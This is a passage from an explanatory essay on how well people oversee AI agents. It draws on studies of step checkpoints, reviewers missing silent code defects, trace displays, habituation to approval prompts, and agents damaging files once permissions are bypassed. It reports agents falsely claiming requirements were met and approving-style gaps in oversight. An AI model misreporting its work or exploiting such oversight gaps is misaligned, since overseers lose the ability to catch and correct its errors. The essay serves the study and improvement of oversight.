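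Most of the time saved would also have been spent waiting for the agent. Execution took 78% of the total time, and looking for errors only 9%. The checkpoints cut the time spent looking for errors by 17%, which is about 4 of the 36 seconds saved, but increased the time spent on confirmations. So nearly all of the net saving came from the agent redoing fewer steps. The office manager would gain little from this if she answers emails while the agent works, and she might lose some time by coming back more often.

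It is less clear how much frequent confirmation tires people. In the survey afterward, 77% of participants disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work, but each session lasted only about 15 minutes. The study also had no group that confirmed every step or stopped at regular intervals, so the participants' results can't show that the model's timing is better than a simple rule such as stopping every four steps.

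The model also assumes that once a person has confirmed a step, everything before it is correct. That assumption works for the wrong ingredient in a cooking game but not for the two revenue figures, which a person can confirm one after the other without noticing that they aren't comparable. Because the model counts only time, it treats a deleted file like any other step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, which would amount to a category rule.

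### Find-Fix-Verify and factored cognition

People were splitting up review well before AI agents existed. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) was a Microsoft Word add-in that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. About 30% of the work returned on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, including one who corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of mistakes, while others changed far too much.

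A method called Find-Fix-Verify divides the job among three groups of workers. To shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers mark passages that could be cut, and the software selects those that at least 20% of them marked. Three to five other workers rewrite each selected passage. Because they only fix what has been marked, they can't pick the easiest error and ignore the rest. Another three to five vote on the rewrites. Workers who wrote one can't vote, so nobody approves their own work.

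Voters caught only about half of the ungrammatical suggestions. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical, and the voters rejected 19 of these. They also rejected 15 of the 89 good ones. In proofreading, workers found 33 of 49 errors, while Word's grammar checker found 15. The workers also found a mistake in the paper itself that eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

Splitting the work also created new errors. In one technical sentence with two matching halves, one worker cut the main phrase from one half, and another worker cut the phrase in parentheses from the other. Either cut would have been fine alone, but together they left the halves mismatched. Neither worker could have known this, because each was shortening a different passage.

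Later researchers asked whether small judgments can be combined into a sound judgment about something large. This approach, called factored cognition, divides a difficult piece of thinking among people who each know only a small part of the whole. Ought (2020), a research organization, first asked people to divide up tasks, then switched to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work. It then tested the approach with film reviews by Roger Ebert.

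In the experiment, an expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotes, and a different expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as one small claim and its quotes. The expert's claim passed if the judges' combined answers accepted every step. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

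With the best settings for combining the judges' answers, accuracy was 55% with no evidence, which is close to chance, 65% with quotes alone, and 69% with smaller claims and quotes. The method that reached 69% rejected 24 of the 25 false claims (96%), but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones (58%). One would expect a reviewer to catch most errors but raise many false alarms in this way if a single doubtful step is enough to reject the whole piece of work.

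Even the 69% is probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought doesn't claim that the extra layer of small claims made a significant difference.

When the method accepted a false claim, the judges had usually overlooked that key evidence was missing. In one example, the claim was that a film features high-school activists. Quotes from a review of the film mentioned "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Other parts of the review made clear that the characters were older and that one was a college graduate, but these clues were too spread out for the opposing expert to fit into a short quote.

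### Giving someone the whole task

The case for reviewing in steps is strongest when the whole task is too much for one person. A firm can send the legal clause to a lawyer and the price table to a buyer, and neither has to understand the other's part. Step checks, such as Tendem's gated steps, can also stop a mistake before it affects later steps. And the review is easier to repeat, because a question like "does this number match this page?" means the same thing to every reviewer.

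When each reviewer checks only one step, no reviewer sees the whole task. Ten people can each truthfully approve one step of a report that answers the wrong question. Adding reviewers to each step won't solve this. Even if the step checks in the ten-step example caught every error within a step, a third of the errors would remain, and only about 93.5% of tasks would be right.

However, a firm can also give some reviewers the whole task. In the ten-step example, suppose another person checks the finished result after the step checks and catches 60% of the tasks that are still wrong. The share of correct tasks rises from 91.0% to 96.4%, with 45 minutes of review in total. About 71% of the errors left after the step checks are cross-step errors, so this person should check whether the parts fit together and answer the request instead of comparing every cell with its source again. If these errors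 are harder to find and she catches only 40% of the faulty tasks, the share rises to 94.6%.

It might be better still to skip the step checks and have two people review the whole task. If the second catches 60% of what the first misses, 97.1% of tasks come out right with only 30 minutes of review. But two people with the same spreadsheet will tend to miss the same things, and if the second catches only 30% of what the first misses, the figure drops to 94.9%.

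A firm can also turn some cross-step errors into within-step errors by changing what it asks reviewers to judge. If the agent has to list the definition, year and currency behind each revenue figure, a reviewer can compare the definitions in a separate step. She can then see that one figure includes delivery charges without reading the full trace or the two annual reports. This only works for problems that someone thought to put on the list. The entries can also be wrong, so she should still check a few against the reports.

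For very long jobs, a summary of this kind may be the only version of the whole that a person can review. Wang and colleagues left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because they believed no person or model reads that much in one pass. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than two hours to read 200,000 characters of ordinary English, not counting time spent checking sources.

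## Whether reviewers find the errors in front of them

Even with a free hour and the suppliers' pages open next to the faulty spreadsheet, the office manager has to notice that the price in row 31 is wrong. A firm can't tell from its own records how often its reviewers notice such errors, because the records only contain the ones somebody found. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in the work they give people to review, or by using work whose errors have already been identified.

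A reviewer can feel careful and be seen checking the work, yet still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of oversight separately. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioral oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the fault.

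### Bugs that pass the tests

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, its code failed the supplied tests, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

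They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They recognized it in four more but failed to fix it, so they caught it in 32 tasks, or 45%. In the running example, reviewers receive 50 faulty jobs and correct 60% of them. If they corrected only 39%, the firm would deliver about 80 faulty jobs out of 1,000 instead of 70.

The average combines very different results for different bugs, so a reviewer's catch rate depends a lot on which bugs she gets. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable program in which the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which merged back-to-back classes into one.

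People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 tasks that ended with the bug still in place, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the bug and 4.12 when they hadn't. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a bug probably makes people feel thorough. Tasks in which people fixed the bug took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, but some of the extra time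 must have gone into the repair.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between fixing defects and experience with agents. If this holds for office work, the firm should give the supplier list to someone who has bought boxes before, even if she has never used an agent.

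### Why the extra checks failed

Most people who missed a bug had tried to check the code. Here is how the 71 tasks with a silent defect ended:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant did extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the bug | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the bug but didn't recognize it | 5 |
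| The participant recognized the bug but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the bug | 28 |

Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code, would suit almost any program. In the billing task, neither of these would necessarily reveal that the program ignored refunds. Even a sensible test with a canceled charge would give the correct result. To find the error, a participant had to either enter a charge and an equal refund for the same person and see that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

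The office manager could easily do the same sort of checking. She might confirm that the spreadsheet has forty rows, that every row has a price, and that the links open. These checks take effort, but they wouldn't reveal that a price listed as per box is actually for a hundred boxes. To find that mistake, she has to think of it and then open the page of a supplier who sells by the hundred.

People can apparently get better at catching silent defects quickly. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks about as often as before (92% of tasks before, 91% after), but more of them recognized the bug. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain, since one participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap". Ordinary reviewers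 rarely get a list of the faults they missed.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

### A better display of the agent's steps

If people miss faults because they don't know where to look, a clearer display of the agent's work might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies with 12 people each. The tuna recipes in the first section came from the initial study, which used the ordinary list of the agent's steps. Another of its tasks was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three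 participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

For the next study, the researchers wrote summaries of finished jobs by hand, using three designs. People rejected 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking may partly reflect the tasks. People's explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a number.

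The last study tested a new interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four:

| | Old display | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
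| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Only the last interval in the table excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The new interface may well have saved time, but the evidence is slightly stronger that it made people surer of their mistakes.

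The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with the old display and the same number with the new one. The number of correct answers they rejected fell from two to none.

One likely reason is that the checklist was based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark next to that requirement.

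### Comparing several sources

Wu and colleagues' tool, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished job into a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and the connections show where the data went next. The spreadsheet of old and new reviews in the last section was one of four jobs in their experiment. The 20 participants made 46 judgments, half with the diagram and half with only the chat window and the results.

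They judged the job correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). They also understood the work better. With the diagram, they recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it. But the benefit varied with the fault:

| Fault | Correct without the diagram | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
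| The prompt mixed up where to send relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent didn't filter out old reviews | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The groups are very small, but the pattern makes sense. The missing sheet for non-fiction books appeared as a missing branch in the diagram, but the diagram's shape couldn't show that a place in a CV was fictional. In the supplier job, a diagram might show that the agent never converted prices per hundred boxes, but it wouldn't show a misread digit.

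People judged correctly most often when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt or by rerunning one step and comparing the result. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they did this, compared with 4 of the 8 in which they looked at both the output and the diagram without comparing them, and 1 of the 10 in which they checked only the output. One person who missed the fault in the CV task explained that they had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, "so I assumed it worked".

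The researchers didn't tell participants to compare sources, so the more capable or careful ones may have done it more often. Every job in the study contained a fault, so the results can't show whether the diagram leads people to reject good work.

The diagram and the checklist probably had different results partly because they drew on different information. Trace2Flow built its diagram from the tools the agent had actually used, so a step that never happened was missing from the diagram. The checklist repeated what the agent claimed. The tasks also differed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used web questions whose answers depended on details of content, and a diagram might not have helped much with those either. Their participants could also use a browser, and many looked up the answers themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

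### Corrections at an X-ray laboratory

These experiments measured reviewers on tasks that somebody had set up for them. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, counted corrections in real scientific work. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, a scientist used a team of agents to map samples of tiny crystals with an X-ray beam. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analyzed the data and chose where to measure next. AI models later went through the messages from three sessions, more than 50 hours of work, and recorded who had first caught each error:

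| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| First caught by the scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| First caught by the lead agent | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| First caught by a specialist agent | 33% | 51% | 34% |

The table counts only errors that someone caught, so the scientist's 9–20% is a share of those errors, not a catch rate. If another 100 errors went uncaught in the first session, the scientist caught 17 of 187, or 9%, instead of 20%. On the other hand, agents caught many of their own errors, and when an agent corrected something before the scientist had looked at it, we don't know whether the scientist would have missed it.

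The labels are a bit uncertain too. Two models from another company checked the corrections, including who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. One confirmed 84% of them and the other 79%. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 sampled corrections. The results also come from a single scientist, so they can't show how much people differ.

In one case, the scientist caught an error that the lead agent had missed. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 mm. A fault in the program had kept the setting from taking effect, and an agent then repaired the fault. The scientist found the error by comparing the setting with the result, much as the successful reviewers in the Trace2Flow study compared their sources.

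### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of faults would together catch 84%, but only if they miss faults independently of each other. As in the ten-step example, the gain shrinks if they tend to miss the same things. If each misses a share *m* of faults:

share that both miss = *m*² + φ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. With *m* at 0.4 and the running example's 50 faulty jobs:

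| φ | Faults that both miss | Faults that at least one catches | Faulty jobs caught out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 42 |
| 0.41 | 26% | 74% | 37 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 70% | 35 |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 30 |

The two middle values come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave people and AI models 3,957 questions from areas that matter for overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. In all, 416 people took part, and the researchers used the most common answer among three people as the human answer. The correlation was 0.41 between human and AI errors, and 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies.

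Answering such questions differs from reviewing a spreadsheet, so the table is only an illustration, but it suggests that a person's check of an AI's work adds more than a check by another AI of similar accuracy. Neither value covers a pair of people.

Two reviewers will miss some of the same faults because some faults are hard for everyone. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues measured for six bugs they planted, at least one of two programmers working separately would fix the refund bug about 94% of the time, but the timetable bug only 16% of the time. Across all six bugs, the pair would fix about 59%, slightly less than the 63% you'd expect if every bug were fixed at the average rate. A second reviewer helps least with the hardest faults, which the first reviewer is also most likely to miss.

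A second reviewer also adds false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct jobs, independently, and the firm sends back any job that either rejects. Of the 150 correct jobs in the running example, the pair would send back 28 or 29, compared with 15 for one reviewer.

Hospitals have long used double checks, especially for dangerous drugs, but there is surprisingly little evidence for them. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review hadn't defined an independent double check or measured whether staff carried one out. In a hospital described in *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, nurses reported five errors in seven months when two people checked, and four in the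 same months of the following year, when one person did. With so few errors, the comparison could easily have missed even a large effect.

Other hospital data are more favorable to double-checking. The study of antimicrobial doses linked it to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, found that medication errors were less likely to have caused harm if two people had checked the medicine. But neither result shows that the second check caused the difference, since hospitals may use double checks for certain drugs or on better-staffed wards.

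The second reviewer may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave a drug in a simulation with planted hazards, and the median participant did one of the seven items in the double check. An office could have the same problem if a colleague sees the manager's initials on the supplier list and adds her own without checking it. To get a second chance of finding the fault, the firm could give the colleague the original request and the suppliers' pages, and not tell her what the manager decided until she has finished.

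### AI help for the reviewer

A firm could also openly provide AI to help reviewers look for faults, as distinct from the chatbots that some hired reviewers use on their own. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

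People were right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. This looks harmless until we separate the questions that the AI got right from those that it got wrong:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Human accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

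On questions the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. But a firm hires a reviewer mainly for the cases when the AI is wrong. If the reviewer's helper runs on the same model as the agent, the wrong answers in the table roughly represent the agent's faulty work. At the table's rates, a reviewer with 50 faulty jobs would catch about 18 on her own and about 10 with Sonnet's help.

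One set of questions closely resembled an actual review: people read detailed plans for an agent and judged whether they were safe. They missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with suggestions from Sonnet, and 15.1% with smaller questions from Gemini.

The researchers didn't design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions from them. Both tools also proposed answers, and an AI critic that only pointed out possible faults might have done better.

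Still, the help could mislead people. Sonnet's list sometimes included the right answer when Sonnet's first choice was wrong. In such cases, on a set of questions about AI deception, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they didn't know which answer was Sonnet's first choice. They may have found it hard to reject a wrong answer that came with a convincing reason.

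The form of an AI's help seems to matter a lot to whether people catch its errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested ways to help people who report illegal content online pick the law it breaks. It compared conventional AI explanations with "evaluative" help, which usually means giving evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of picking the right law were about 11 times as high with evaluative help (95% interval 4 to 28). For example, if 30% of people chose correctly with conventional explanations, about 82% would do so with evaluative help. People were much worse at overruling the AI when its answer was nearly right than when it was far off.

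Evidence can also be useful when the accompanying verdict is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking assistant that people used on sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI did worse than people on these sentences, so following its verdicts could do harm, but its search results and quotes might still help someone reach the right answer. For the supplier list, this favors a tool that shows the relevant line of each supplier's page next to the price, rather than one that marks each row "correct".

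Letting the reviewer judge first might also help. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos without help and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, so the AI seldom misled them. But they objected to only 44% of the planted errors, and to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the AI was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

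### Paid experts with real stakes

The participants in these experiments did not risk losing a client if they missed a fault. One of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more carefully if the task were serious. A lawyer who signs a contract review has more reason to be thorough, and she probably knows more about contracts than an intermediate programmer knows about Python. Paid experts could therefore catch a much larger share of faults than the 30–65% that people caught in the agent studies.

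Laboratory conditions also make detection easier in some ways. A third of the programming tasks had silent defects, half of the web answers were wrong, and every job in the Trace2Flow study was faulty. In the running example, only a quarter of the jobs that reviewers receive are faulty, and only a tenth would be if they reviewed every job. Participants also had one short task in front of them and knew that researchers were watching, while an expert at work may have thirty more jobs to finish that day.

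Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In the opioid simulation, hospital staff did a version of their own job, though again without a real patient. Only 55% spotted a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record. None of these experiments varied pay or liability, so they can't show how much either would improve the catch rate.

A hybrid service could measure how often its experts catch errors by planting known faults in their normal work and removing any they miss before delivery. If the true catch rate is around 60%, about 92 planted faults would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. The faults would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because planting only obvious ones would make the estimate too high.

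## How attention changes with repetition and volume

The experiments in the last section gave each person only a few tasks, but the fifth premise requires the reviewer to still recognize faults on the five-hundredth review. If the office manager's firm sends one job in five to the same reviewer, that reviewer reaches the five-hundredth review after 2,500 jobs. People tend to use "fatigue" to explain whatever goes wrong by then, which includes at least four different problems, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

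### Four kinds of decline

Attention declines within a session through ordinary tiredness. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by radar operators who missed signals on long watches. People watched a pointer that moved once a second around a blank clock face, and pressed a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26–28% in each of the next three. If agent review follows the same pattern, more faults will get through late in a session, and a rest will help.

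Tiredness doesn't always matter this much in real jobs. In England, two people read each screening mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether it helped to have the second reader go through each batch in reverse order, so that the two didn't tire on the same images. Among about 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. If detection had dropped sharply toward the end of each batch, the reversed order should have made a bigger difference. Supplier lists are also more varied than a jumping pointer, so Mackworth's figures may overstate how quickly people tire when reviewing the lists.

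Habituation depends on how often someone has repeated the same kind of review, not on how long they have been working. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up message repeatedly, then changed some of its text. With an ordinary design, people were about a third as likely to respond to the change after many repetitions as after a few. This suggests that reviewers will also habituate to approval prompts, which mostly look alike. Rest may not help, because the next day's prompts will look the same.

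People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. So as an agent improves, its reviewer may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

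Fewer faults get past the reviewer when the agent improves, even though she misses a larger share of them. Suppose she reviews 1,000 jobs and misses faults at the rates in that experiment. If 100 jobs are faulty, she misses 16. If the agent improves and only 10 are faulty, she misses 3, but she does about 143 reviews for every fault she catches, instead of 12.

The slowest decline is the loss of skill that comes from no longer doing the work oneself. Here is how the four might appear in the supplier job:

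| Decline | Comes from | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Too long without a rest | Checks row 38 less carefully than row 3, but starts well the next morning |
| Habituation | Many similar reviews | Approves the 80th email without reading the address, even first thing in the morning |
| Missing rare faults | Few faults in the pile | Overlooks the only wrong price in 500 rows |
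| Loss of skill | No longer buying boxes herself | Reads the price carefully but can't tell that it is too low |

### 400 reviewers of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this kind of change in people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work. They used public software projects on GitHub, where agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submit pull requests. From about seven months of data, they picked the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these. Together, these people wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

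| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

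Reviewers only left comments in most reviews, so an approval rate of 27.9% doesn't mean that they rejected everything else. Among reviews where they approved the code or asked for changes, the share of approvals rose from about 71% to 88%.

The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the two ends of the record. Between the earlier and later halves, the approval rate rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is consistent with a steady rise, which produces a bigger gap between the ends than between the halves. The paper also presents the drop in requested changes from 11.2% to 5.6% as a comparison of halves, but its breakdown by tenths implies a smaller drop, from about 9% to 7%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

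One of the three explanations Yu and colleagues consider is justified trust. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it, and the companies behind the four main agents did update them during 2025. The approval rate for agents' code rose while the rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so it's unlikely that reviewers just became more lenient about everything. But these rates can't distinguish justified trust from habituation to agents' work in particular.

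The researchers tried to rule out other explanations for the rise in approvals. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, so shorter changes don't explain it, though size is a poor measure of quality. In a statistical model, approval was associated with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But each reviewer's count rises as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate over seven months.

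Workload is another possible explanation. The longer delays suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog and may have rushed through it. But the delay between a pull request opening and its review includes nights, weekends and time spent on other projects, so it doesn't measure reading time. Reviews with longer delays were also not clearly more likely to end in approval (the average correlation was 0.08, which could be due to chance).

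Yu and colleagues favor the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.556). The researchers argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because better code would also lead the same reviewers to approve more and comment less. Reviewers have less to say about good code, and an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes.

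The results for individual agents don't settle the question either. The rise was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). For Devin it was 3.8 points, with an interval that includes zero, and the groups for the other two agents were small. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by about 9 to 10 points each. The reviewers may have changed, or all three products may have improved.

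The main gap is that nobody measured the quality of the code. Rising approval alone can't prove that reviewers became careless, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 jobs wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones and approve everything else:

| | Jobs approved | Faulty jobs approved |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 82 | 12 |
| Later, if the agent makes half as many errors | 91 | 6 |
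| Later, if reviewers catch half as many errors | 91 | 21 |

The approval rate rises from 82% to 91% in both cases, but the number of faulty jobs that get through halves in one and nearly doubles in the other. To tell which has happened, someone would have to plant defects in both early and late reviews, or have fresh reviewers regrade a sample from each period.

### What users do with approval prompts

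The best-known figures on approval prompts are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic wrote in its engineering post on automatic approval that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without reading, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of commands were harmless, even a user who read every prompt carefully would approve about 97% of them.

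Anthropic's experiment with planted commands avoids this problem, because the right answer was always to refuse. The paid testers, who had little at stake, caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. Anthropic reports that they blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness and habituation could each explain this drop, and the experiment can't separate them. It also isn't clear whether Anthropic chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If not, people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

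Even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so rest breaks alone would not have prevented most of these approvals. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, catches everything until it reaches its capacity.

The experiment also roughly shows how much a person adds to the automatic check. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. If users were as inattentive as the testers, asking them to approve everything the software had already passed would add many prompts and catch few of the commands it missed.

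Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. About half of the command-line version's active users have written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command. The overall approval rate therefore leaves out many actions that never produced a prompt.

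### When unread prompts lead to damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports on how AI agents can damage or leak files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub. In 158 of them, someone had suffered actual harm, such as a wiped drive. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that hadn't caused any known damage.

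Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do anything without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports had both problems. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what she is approving.

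The share of all such accidents caused by inattentive users may differ from a third, because people post about disasters more often than about near misses, and nobody knows how many agent sessions there were. The causes also overlap, with the model's mistakes contributing to the accidents in 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to those in 218. Turning off prompts may also be sensible when the user can easily restore the files. Still, it is clear from the reports that more attention would have prevented only some of the damage, because some prompts don't show what matters.

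Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide about permissions. They first interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom described becoming less careful: "after that, I stopped caring". They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approve requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully.

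These are self-reports, which could easily understate how often people stop reading, and the sample came from professional contacts and online communities. Still, the answers suggest that people review some requests more carefully than others. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. That could be a good use of limited attention as long as dangerous actions look dangerous, but some look routine, such as an email addressed to the wrong Murphy.

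Time pressure also affects review. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said they wouldn't read anything and would ship it if it passed a test. A busy reviewer may therefore skip a check on the first prompt of the day, before tiredness or habituation sets in. Another interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. For these reasons, Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat a long run of approvals as proof that a user wants the software to approve such actions in future.

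Having users write rules once, while they are still paying attention, blocked less overreach than either having them approve each action or leaving the decision to a model in an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They chose "ask" for most of their rules, which sent the decisions back to them at the busiest moment, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

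### Experienced users approve less but interrupt more

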